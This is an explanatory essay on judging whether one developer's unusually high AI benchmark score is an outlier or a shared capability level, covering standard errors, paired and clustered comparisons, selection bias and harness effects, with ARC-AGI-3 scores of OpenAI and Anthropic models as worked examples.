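# How to tell one developer's benchmark outlier from a capability level that several developers have reached

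## What are the two readings of an unusually high score?

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Occasionally a model from one developer (the organisation that trained it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) scores far above every other model on a benchmark. The score may be a developer-specific outlier, meaning that it depends on something that developer did and comparable models from other developers don't show it. Or it may be the first sign of a shared capability level, a level of performance that models from several developers have reached, or soon will, under comparable conditions.

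In an invented example, Lab A's model solves 124 of the 200 tasks on a benchmark (62%), while the models of Labs B, C and D solve 100 (50%), 98 (49%) and 102 (51%). The three rivals are within four tasks of one another, and Lab A's model solves 22 more than the best of them.

A model always takes a benchmark through a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and token budget around it. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, and the budget caps how many the model may use. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the evaluation harness, which hands out tasks, records each attempt and grades it, from the agent harness, which lets the model call tools and act over many steps. It describes a test of an agent as a test of the harness and the model together. The 62% is therefore a score for Lab A's model combined with the harness it ran in. Published comparisons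 often mix harnesses. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the results they collected from outside sources generally don't use the same harness for different models on the same benchmark.

A forecaster who thinks 62% is the new general level will expect Labs B, C and D to reach it soon, while one who thinks it is peculiar to Lab A will not change the industry trend. A regulator has to choose between a rule for one firm and a rule for all of them. A developer that ties its safeguards to a capability threshold, a level of performance fixed in advance, wants to know whether its own next model will match a rival's score.

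### Two axes, four cells

A strength can vary in how many kinds of task it covers and in how many developers have it. The combinations for the four labs are below.

| | Narrow strength | Broad strength |
|---|---|---|
| **One developer** | Lab A's model leads on this benchmark and is ordinary elsewhere | Lab A's model leads nearly everywhere |
| **Several developers** | All four labs train for this test and reach 62%, and their models are ordinary elsewhere | All four labs reach 62%, and their models do about as well on other tests |

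Anthropic's Claude models are the best-known example of a narrow strength associated with one developer. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research institute Epoch AI, applies principal component analysis to a large table of benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models. One component captured about half the variance and had positive weights on all its main benchmarks. This is the general capability factor, along which models tend to improve on everything at once. A much weaker component had positive weights on agentic work, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, which is why it is called "Claudiness".

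Ho and colleagues found something similar with a different method. They predicted each model's score on each benchmark from a single capability number, then compared the predictions with the actual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Google's Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence of specialisation, and the "Claudiness" component is only borderline significant. Both analyses draw on Epoch AI's data, so they are not fully independent.

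A narrow strength can still be real. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may score low on its general index despite being very capable within their domain. The mistake is to infer broad capability from a narrow strength. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) calls this step the "meaning gap" and describes how developers generalise from a benchmark score to a claim about capability, which readers then amplify.

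OpenAI's GPT-4 is the clearest case of a single developer holding a broad lead. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A developer's lead may last longer than any of its models' leads, though, because one OpenAI model can succeed another.

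Several developers' models can also share a strength that doesn't extend beyond the test. One cause is contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models (models before the later stages of training that turn them into assistants) reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that weren't in their input. The same work re-ran an earlier test, MaxxBench, in which strong scores on familiar tasks drop sharply after slight changes to the requirements or the starting code. Models can also gain an advantage without leakage. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that one model may beat another because it has had more exposure to that type of task. A remedy called train-before-test gives every model practice on the task before the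 comparison. If Labs B, C and D all trained their models specifically for the 200 tasks and reached 62% next spring, a simple count of developers would suggest a shared capability, even though the scores mostly reflected similar preparation for the test.

Broad strength shared by several developers is easier to find. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an ECI of 150. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 table, six other developers have a model with a higher score: Anthropic at 161.0, Google DeepMind at 155.1, Meta at 154.6, Alibaba at 153.2, Z.ai at 152.7 and Moonshot at 151.4. GPT-5's interval runs from 147.3 to 156.3, so on the published intervals only Anthropic's model is clearly above it. It is safer to describe the other five as about the level of GPT-5.

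At least among capability tests, a model that scores well on one usually scores well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical order), and still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Some of that agreement presumably comes from the gap between weak and strong models, which nearly any test will detect. The correlations are weaker evidence that two benchmarks would rank the top four models in the same order.

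### A score as a sum of terms

The cells are coarse, and a real lead usually has more than one cause. It helps to write a score as a sum:

score = general capability + developer-by-benchmark term + model-specific term + harness term + noise

Percentages don't add well near 0 or 100, so statisticians add on the log-odds scale, where a score *p* becomes ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Ho and colleagues model the general part as α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α a slope that depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. When C equals D the model scores 50%. With the other terms added, this becomes

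$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b) + S_{d,b} + M_{m,b} + H + \varepsilon$$

for model *m*, developer *d* and benchmark *b*. S is the developer-by-benchmark term, M the model-specific term, H the effect of the harness and ε the noise. Lab A's 62% is 0.49 on this scale and Lab B's 50% is 0. Difficulty is the same for both and drops out, so the 0.49 has to come from differences in capability, S, M, H and ε. A different kind of evidence isolates each:

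- General capability: the model's scores on many other benchmarks show how well it ought to do on this one.
- Developer-by-benchmark term: several models from the same developer, of different sizes or generations, have residuals in the same direction on the same benchmark.
- Model-specific term: one model has a residual that its siblings from the same developer lack under the same conditions.
- Harness term: an evaluator runs the same models through more than one harness and sees how far the scores move.
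- Noise: an evaluator repeats the run with nothing changed, and also tries fresh tasks of the same kind.

Several studies each estimate part of this sum. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, split scores on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning benchmark, into training compute, progress shared by the whole field, a developer term and a model-specific remainder. The remainder accounted for 32% to 47% of the variation, depending on which models they included, so it would be rash to credit everything unexplained about Lab A's score to Lab A as a company. Their main regression covers only one benchmark, so it can't distinguish a developer that is good at everything from one that is good at that test. In the sum above, an across-the-board advantage goes into C, and only the part peculiar to the benchmark goes into S.

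*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) estimated an interaction of this kind across six benchmarks and more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard for open models. Differences between benchmarks accounted for 43% of the variance in scores, differences between contributors for 8.6%, and the contributor-by-benchmark interaction for 3.7%. A contributor was whoever uploaded a model, often one adapted from another organisation's, so the 3.7% is only a rough proxy for S.

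The split is not the same in every field. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) ran a comparable analysis on safety benchmarks, with five models, four harnesses and four benchmarks, and found that the model-by-benchmark interaction accounted for about 59% of the random variance. Five models is a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that does well on one safety test will do well on another, even if scores on capability tests agree closely.

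Evaluators also can't separate the terms if they do too few runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which deals with benchmarks that use a language model as the judge, shows that with one run per task, the interaction between system, task and judge can't be separated from run-to-run noise, so its design uses three. Even with repeated runs, Lab A's model may well be better at these 200 tasks but no better at other similar tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions, and two models can differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second.

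All of this matters most for the top score in a table. Choosing the highest of many scores also selects for lucky noise, a favourable harness and a good match between model and test. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked their leaderboard by the general factor alone, only one of the roughly forty models in the original top 1% stayed there, though about 90% stayed in the top tenth. Comparing four flagship models leaves less room for such selection than ranking thousands, but the bias is in the same direction.

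### Lasting peculiarity or early arrival

The right reading can change over time, because other developers may later gain a strength that only one has now. A high score may be an early arrival, where the others reach the same level after a lag, or a lasting peculiarity, where they don't, at least on that kind of task.

Reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before they answer, look like a case of early arrival. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models a little over six months later, at the end of March 2025, with an ECI of 144.6 against 142.7 for the full version of o1. Because the list includes only record-setters, it would omit a rival that matched OpenAI sooner without beating it.

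Claude's profile has lasted longer. The five most "Claude-y" models in Epoch AI's analysis were released between June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and May 2025 (Claude Opus 4). Competitors released many models in that time without developing the same mix of strengths.

Suppose Lab A's result came out this morning, and its model scored 62% while the other three labs' models scored 50%, 49% and 51%. The result could be early arrival, in which case the other labs will be near 62% in a few months, or it could be a lasting peculiarity. Both hypotheses give today's scores about the same probability, so the scores don't change the odds between them, however many times the four models are re-run on the same day.

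On the day a high score is published, the remaining evidence is the record of past lags between developers. For broad strengths, that record favours early arrival, where one developer is first to a level that others will reach. Ho and colleagues found the top ten models within about 0.2 units of one another on a scale where the frontier moves 0.55 units a year, which puts the leading labs perhaps a few months apart. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. These lags are measured on a general index, however, and may be a poor guide to a single benchmark where one lab has put in unusual effort.

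How poor depends on why the general factor exists, which Epoch AI's "Claudiness" essay leaves open. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, and Labs B, C and D would reach 62% just by making better models. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers pay for each one, so the other labs would catch up only if they thought these tasks were worth the money. The essay treats Claude's uneven profile as weak evidence for the contingent world. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described the same uncertainty about cyber capability: it was unclear whether two models far above the trend were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

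## Is the gap larger than chance?

Lab A's 12-point lead over Lab B is worth explaining only if it would show up again, and two kinds of luck could have produced it. The 200 tasks are a sample of the similar tasks the benchmark's makers might have written, and a different 200 might have suited Lab A's model less. A language model also gives different answers to the same task on different attempts, so a second run on the same 200 tasks probably wouldn't end with exactly 124 successes.

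Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score along these lines. If A(x, ε) is a model's result on task x in run ε, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\varepsilon}[A] = \mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\varepsilon[A]\big] + \mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon[A]\big]$$

The first term on the right is task variance, or how much the model's success rate differs from task to task. The second is run variance, or how much its results on a single task differ between runs. Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of run variance, but reducing the effect of task variance requires more tasks.

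Repeating the whole benchmark several times and reporting the spread of the totals measures only the run variance. In Wang's example, two models never change their answers to 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right while the other gets 52. Rerunning them gives no spread, but a fresh set of 100 questions could easily reverse their order, because the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5 from one set to another. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, for basing its confidence intervals on run variance alone.

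Run variance is enough for a claim about these 200 tasks only, but a claim about capability must also include the variance from the choice of tasks. NIST draws the same distinction. In its summary of the full report, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), NIST adds that the usual standard error formula is valid for the wider set of similar questions but gives intervals that are too wide for the fixed benchmark.

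### The error on a 12-point gap

The standard error of a proportion p measured on n tasks, with one run per task, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 3.4 points for Lab A's 62% and 3.5 points for Lab B's 50%. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.4² + 3.5²), or about 4.9 points, and the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 2 to 22 points. If the two models were equal, a gap at least this large in Lab A's favour would occur with probability 0.0075. Lab A is therefore probably ahead, but the size of its lead is very uncertain.

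The scores are not independent, though, because both models took the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. A paired comparison takes this into account:

$$\mathrm{Var}[A-B] = \mathrm{Var}[A] + \mathrm{Var}[B] - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}[A,B]$$

With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the error falls from 4.9 points to about 3.5, and the interval narrows to roughly 5 to 19 points. At that correlation, Lab A's model solves about 38 tasks that Lab B's model fails, Lab B's model solves about 14 that Lab A's fails, and they get the same result on the other 148. With no correlation, the split would be 62 against 38. The difference would still be 24 tasks, but the models would disagree on 100 tasks instead of about 52.

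A correlation of 0.5 is also realistic. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that the paired variance is usually about the same as the variance of a single model's score. For two models with similar scores, this implies a correlation of about 0.5. Anyone who has only the published totals can therefore use the error of one score as a rough estimate of the error of the gap.

Several runs per task reduce the error further. With K runs of each of N tasks, and V standing for the two parts of the paired variance,

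$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_{task} + V_{run}/K}{N}}$$

On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Wang found that the task part of the standard error was typically less than half the run part, and so less than a fifth of the variance. If the task part were exactly a fifth of the variance in Lab A and Lab B's comparison, five runs per task would reduce the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.1, and no number of runs would reduce it below 1.6. By Wang's figures for HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two typical models needs a gap of 11 points to reach the conventional 5% significance level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging over many runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

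None of these methods is new. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gave the paired and clustered formulas for language models and suggested that developers publish pairwise differences with their standard errors and correlations. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, still finds that the literature mostly reports scores without error bars. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft voluntary practices, and NIST took comments on them until 31 March 2026.

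### How much reruns vary

Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) measured run-to-run variation in *ReasonBENCH*. They tested 12 models with the same direct prompts. Separately, they tested ten reasoning strategies, such as searching a tree of partial solutions, on one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. They ran each model and each strategy 30 times on each of six benchmarks, changing nothing between runs. The benchmarks covered arithmetic puzzles, code, science problems, sonnets and two kinds of question answering, with 50 to 109 items each.

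Potamitis and colleagues found that single runs were an unreliable guide to rank. On HotpotQA, where a system has to combine facts from several documents, OpenAI's o4-mini outscored Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of head-to-head runs. The best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77%. In ten pairings of a model with a benchmark, the score had a standard deviation of at least 4 points across runs. Setting the sampling temperature (which controls randomness in the choice of each token) to zero didn't remove the spread. They suggest that one possible cause is the way providers batch requests on their servers.

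They then divided the variance of item-level scores among its sources. Repeats accounted for only 0.6% when they compared models and 1.2% when they compared strategies. The main sources were item difficulty, the interaction between system and item, and the interaction between benchmark and system (particular systems do well on particular benchmarks). The measured factors left 26.7% of the variance unexplained for models and 24.8% for strategies.

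The head-to-head results are hard to reconcile with the 0.6%, which would suggest that one run is enough. This is probably because of how the decomposition defines a repeat. Its repeat term covers only runs that go better or worse as a whole. If a model solves item 17 in the first run and fails it in the second, and does the opposite on item 40, both changes count toward the unexplained quarter. On a test of 50 or 100 items, enough of these flips go the same way to move the total by several points.

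Other tests vary more between runs. On *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, scores varied more between trials than between scenarios on all nine metrics. No single number of repeats suits every benchmark. In *ReasonBENCH*, the median 95% interval for a model was about 5 points wide after three runs, 3.2 after ten and 1.9 after 30. A statistical model can reduce the number of runs needed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that estimates from five trials per task, fitted with a mixture of beta distributions, tracked a reference built from 80 trials.

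For Lab A, the large benchmark-by-system interaction matters more than the repeated runs. If Lab A's model happens to suit these tasks, the 12-point gap will appear in every rerun. Reruns can show that the gap is stable, but it may still be specific to one benchmark.

### Related tasks count for less

The formulas so far assume that each task is a separate piece of evidence. Many benchmarks contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about one passage or several bugs from one code repository, and a model that does well on one task in a group tends to do well on the others. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives Miller's correction:

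$$SE_{clustered}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i\,d_j$$

Here d is a task's result minus the average over all n tasks, and the sum covers every pair of tasks in the same group. In a paired comparison, a task's result is the difference between the two models' results on it. The added sum is positive when tasks in the same group mostly deviate from the average in the same direction.

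If Lab A's benchmark had 40 groups of five tasks, and the differences within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the variance would rise by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2. The 200 tasks would then give only as much precision as about 91 independent ones. The paired error would rise from 3.5 points to 5.2, which would more than cancel the gain from pairing.

Repeated runs of the same task are also a group of this kind. Five runs of 200 tasks give 1,000 scores from only 200 tasks, so an evaluator who enters n = 1,000 in the simple formula will overstate the precision. *evalci* reports that correctly clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If that applied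 to Lab A's paired error of 3.5 points, the true figure would be between about 6 and 9, and the 12-point lead would be marginal at best.

When a benchmark has both groups and repeats, a hierarchical bootstrap is often easier than a formula. It simulates new versions of the experiment from the data at hand:

1. Draw 200 tasks at random from the 200, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. If the tasks come in groups, draw whole groups.
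2. For each drawn task, draw runs with replacement from Lab A's runs on that task, and do the same for Lab B.
3. Compute the gap between the two models.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps.

The first step has to keep both models' results on a task together, or the advantage of pairing disappears. Each task's average already contains some run-to-run noise, so the second step makes the interval a little too wide when there are few runs. For a claim about the fixed 200 tasks alone, the evaluator skips the first step and resamples only the runs.

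### When there are only ten attempts

Some tests are too long or expensive to run 200 times. On a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack, an evaluator may make ten attempts per model, and the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests produced counts of about this size. The usual formula for the standard error is unreliable with so few attempts. If a model has no successes in ten attempts, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to fail every time.

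Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known success rates and checked how often different intervals contained the true rate. Even at 100 questions, the usual 95% interval, which is based on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short on small tests, so the procedure above does not solve the problem for a sample of ten. They recommend either the Wilson interval, which a standard software package provides, or a Bayesian interval. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval always contains the true rate at least as often as its stated confidence level, but it is wider than necessary.

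| Successes in 10 | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 3 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% |

Three successes in ten is therefore compatible with a true success rate of 10% and with one of 60%.

Fisher's exact test compares two such counts by holding the total number of successes fixed and counting the ways they could be divided between the models. If one model has three successes in ten attempts and another has none, there are 1,140 ways to place the three successes among the 20 attempts. In 120 of these, or 10.5%, all three belong to the first model. The two-sided test also counts the reverse result, which is equally likely, so the p-value is about 0.21. Three in ten against six in ten gives a p-value of about 0.37. Against a rival with no successes in ten, a model needs five before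 the p-value falls below 0.05. A high p-value doesn't show that two models are equal; that requires an equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance.

Bowyer and colleagues point out that Fisher's test is conservative, and the Bayesian method they prefer makes the same data look like stronger evidence of a gap. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, three successes in ten against none in ten gives a probability of about 95% that the first model has the higher rate. But that assumption treats the two models as unrelated, whereas leading developers' models usually perform similarly. An evaluator who took this into account would be less sure that the first model's rate is higher.

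Being the first lab to succeed may be weaker evidence of a gap than three successes against none, though it sounds more impressive. If four labs' models each had the same 5% chance of success per attempt, and each made ten attempts, exactly one lab would have a success about 34% of the time, and it would get the headline for being first despite being no better than the others.

A first success can still be strong evidence that at least one model can now do a task. Wang notes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, because the chance of success beforehand was almost zero. But a single success is little evidence of how far that model is ahead of its rivals.

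Scoring partial progress gives more information per attempt. Wang observes that pass-or-fail scoring returns a single bit after a great deal of work, and that smaller, harder tests will probably need to provide more information per attempt. If a cyber range had 20 stages, Lab A's model might complete 14 on average and Lab B's model 9, each with a standard deviation of 4. With ten attempts each, the five-stage gap has a standard error of 1.8 and a p-value of about 0.01. The same 20 attempts could easily have produced three full completions for Lab A and none for Lab B, a difference with a p-value of 0.21. However, if only the last stage requires an unusual ability, a lead in the average number of stages completed may not predict which model will finish.

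### The most striking result is partly luck

All these calculations assume that someone chose the comparison before seeing the scores. But a benchmark usually gets attention because one lab's score on it looks remarkable.

The unpaired gap between Lab A and Lab B had a one-sided probability of 0.0075. If the two labs' models were equally good on 20 benchmarks with separate tasks, the chance of at least one lead this improbable for Lab A would be

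$$1-(1-0.0075)^{20} \approx 0.14$$

A gap that chance would produce on a given benchmark 1 time in 130 will appear on at least one of 20 benchmarks about 1 time in 7. The probability is higher still if a lead by any of the four labs would have made news. To keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5% across 20 benchmarks, an evaluator can require a probability below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 on each. The unpaired result, at 1 in 130 (about 0.008), fails that test. The paired result, at about 0.0003, passes, and allowing for 20 comparisons raises it only to about 0.6%.

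Choosing the top model on one benchmark has a similar effect. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) tested this by splitting the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, 200 times each. They used one half to pick the leader and the other to score it again. The leader's two scores differed by 2.38 points on average. The models were not rerun, so the difference came from which tasks fell into which half.

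To correct for this, they repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from a benchmark, picked the top-scoring model on each, and measured how far its score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then rescaled the average excess to account for the smaller number of tasks, which gave an estimate of how much the leader's score was inflated. The correction reduced the error in the split-half test to 0.73 points.

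On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 coding tasks, the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was an estimated 0.9 points too high. The top 13 of the 173 entries were too close to separate clearly. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. The estimated inflation was largest, at 3.86 points, on a LiveBench category with only 50 tasks. Halving the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

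Picking the best of four models can't easily account for Lab A's 11-point lead over the runner-up. If all four labs' models had a true success rate of 53% and their results were correlated at 0.5, the best of the four would score about 2.6 points above its true rate on average. Picking this benchmark out of many might account for more of the lead, but the correction by Xu and colleagues covers only the choice among models.

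Selection also explains why a striking result tends to shrink on a second test. A measured gap is the true gap plus luck, and large measured gaps are more likely to have had good luck. The second test has luck of its own, which is zero on average. If the true gaps between two labs across benchmarks average zero and have a standard deviation of τ, and everything is roughly normal, the best estimate of one true gap is

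$$\text{measured gap}\times\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+SE^2}$$

With τ at 5 points, Lab A's 12-point gap implies a true gap of about 6 points if the error is 4.9, and about 8 if the error is 3.5. We should expect gaps of that size on 200 new tasks. Rerunning the old tasks should shrink the gap less, because any luck in the choice of tasks remains and only the random variation between runs changes.

A drop from 12 points to 8 is therefore not evidence that Lab A cheated or that its model has got worse. An evaluator who retests only the surprising leader will often see such drops and can easily mistake them for rivals catching up. Retesting all four labs' models on new tasks avoids that error because it also remeasures any rival that had bad luck the first time.

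## Does the gap survive a change of test conditions?

A rerun of Lab A's model on the same 200 tasks also reuses the harness, the prompts, the scoring rule and the choices of whoever set them up. Any of these could explain the 12-point gap. To find out whether one of them does, someone has to repeat the test with that one changed.

Researchers call every such repeat a replication, although different repeats rule out different explanations:

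| What changes | What this can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer reruns its own model | A lucky run | A favourable harness, grading errors, leaked tasks |
| An independent evaluator runs the model in the developer's set-up | A lucky run, misreporting, many grading errors | A favourable harness, leaked tasks |
| An evaluator runs every model in a common harness | Better software around Lab A's model | A harness that happens to suit one model, leaked tasks |
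| An evaluator runs every model on freshly written tasks | Memorised answers, luck in the choice of tasks | Practice on that type of task, a strength confined to this benchmark |

An independent run is not fully independent if the evaluator reaches the model through the developer's own service, because the evaluator has to trust that the service provides the model the developer reported on. Fresh tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, but this matters less if the evaluator tests all four labs' models on them, since a change in difficulty should move all the scores in the same direction.

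Even then, results from one fresh set of tasks are rarely conclusive. Suppose Lab A's lead over Lab B falls from 12 points to 3 on 200 new tasks. On the same assumptions as before, selection alone should shrink the lead to about 8 points. Given the uncertainty in both that estimate and the new measurement, a lead of 3 is only about 1.1 standard deviations below the expected lead, which is weak evidence that Lab A's model had seen the old tasks.

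All four repeats keep the developer the same. If Lab A's lead survives all of them, it's a real property of Lab A's model, but Lab A may still be the only developer to have reached that level.

### A developer's score and an independent one

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. The non-profit ARC Prize maintains it and scores models on how efficiently they use moves compared with people. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, presumably because the score also penalises wasted moves.

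ARC Prize divides the games into three sets to guard against leaks. The first has 25 public demonstration games. According to Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, another 55 are "semi-private", open only to trusted partners such as the large AI labs. A third, private set determines the final scores of prize entries, because the semi-private games could still leak while a lab's model plays them.

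In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's difficulty to the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

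OpenAI reran the public games through its own API with two settings changed. One kept the reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

On the public games alone, the settings raised the score about threefold, from 13.3% to 38.3%. The 38.3% is about five times the official 7.8%, but those two scores come from different games as well as different harnesses. The gap between 7.8% and 13.3% could arise because the public games are easier or because they appeared in the model's training data.

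The Decoder reported OpenAI's result as a claim that Sol beats Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 30.16% for that model, from a run that didn't use OpenAI's settings and tested only one level of reasoning effort because the testing window was short. OpenAI got its 38.3% in its own harness, so the two scores don't show which model is better. ARC Prize had already warned that self-reported scores often differ in their choice of tasks and prompts, among other things.

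### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 and published two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize ran both tests on the semi-private games, so neither the tasks nor the evaluator can explain the difference.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the 62.7% came from its Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. It gives a model all the information needed to solve the games, but the model has to choose what to carry forward in visible notes. The 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. OpenAI had argued for both retained reasoning and compaction in July.

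ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each harness (costs are to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
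| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores are the best result in each harness, and they come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. A bigger budget can't explain the gap, because the Provider Adapter runs cost less at every effort level. Where both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and were about 3.66 times faster.

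Effort also matters far more in the Standard harness, where scores span 45 points across effort levels, than in the Provider Adapter, where they span about 3. A plausible reason is that a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to think hard every time to recover it. That doesn't explain why Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as at low effort in the Standard harness.

Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness is the figure to use for comparing developers, because ARC Prize designed that harness to test every provider's model through the same interface. That score is about 33 points above the 30.16% Opus 5 scored in July, before ARC Prize reported a second harness. But Opus 5 ran at high effort, and Astra scored 54.8% at that setting, which reduces its lead to about 25 points. Even this comparison is rough, since each developer decides what "high" means for its own model.

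TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how coverage instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. TNW's own launch story had made the same comparison. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, which is a very large improvement even without the adapter.

### Does a common harness handicap some models?

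OpenAI objects that the Standard harness tests a model under conditions the model wasn't built for. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning in the conversation, and deploys them the same way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. Removing that reasoning could penalise an OpenAI model more than a rival that puts more of its thinking into visible notes.

In the sum of terms for a benchmark score, the harness has a single term, H. A common harness removes H from a comparison only if H is the same for every model, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that it varies too much to cancel. On the log-odds scale, changing the harness added about 1.4 for Sol and 3.7 for Astra at max effort. The calculation is crude, since the two models played different sets of games and the score isn't a simple success rate.

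According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied in July that it leaves provider-specific settings out of its official scores to keep the comparison fair. It was still disputed whether the official harness had used an older interface that lacked features found in Claude's. If it had, the harness was less neutral than it looked. ARC Prize argues more broadly that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only what the Standard harness provides.

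A provider's harness raises the opposite worry, that the software accounts for part of the score. Retained reasoning seems a fairly minor concern, because the harness only returns what the model produced. A code sandbox is a greater one. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could execute its own code, and it wrote maze solvers, planners and small software libraries for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

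In the most extreme example, Strands Agents reports that Opus 5, which has a verified score of 30.16%, scored 99.95% in the company's own open-source harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and ARC Prize warns on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* that it can't verify the authenticity of self-reported results. But if the figure is even roughly right, much of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra's 99.9% came from the software around the models.

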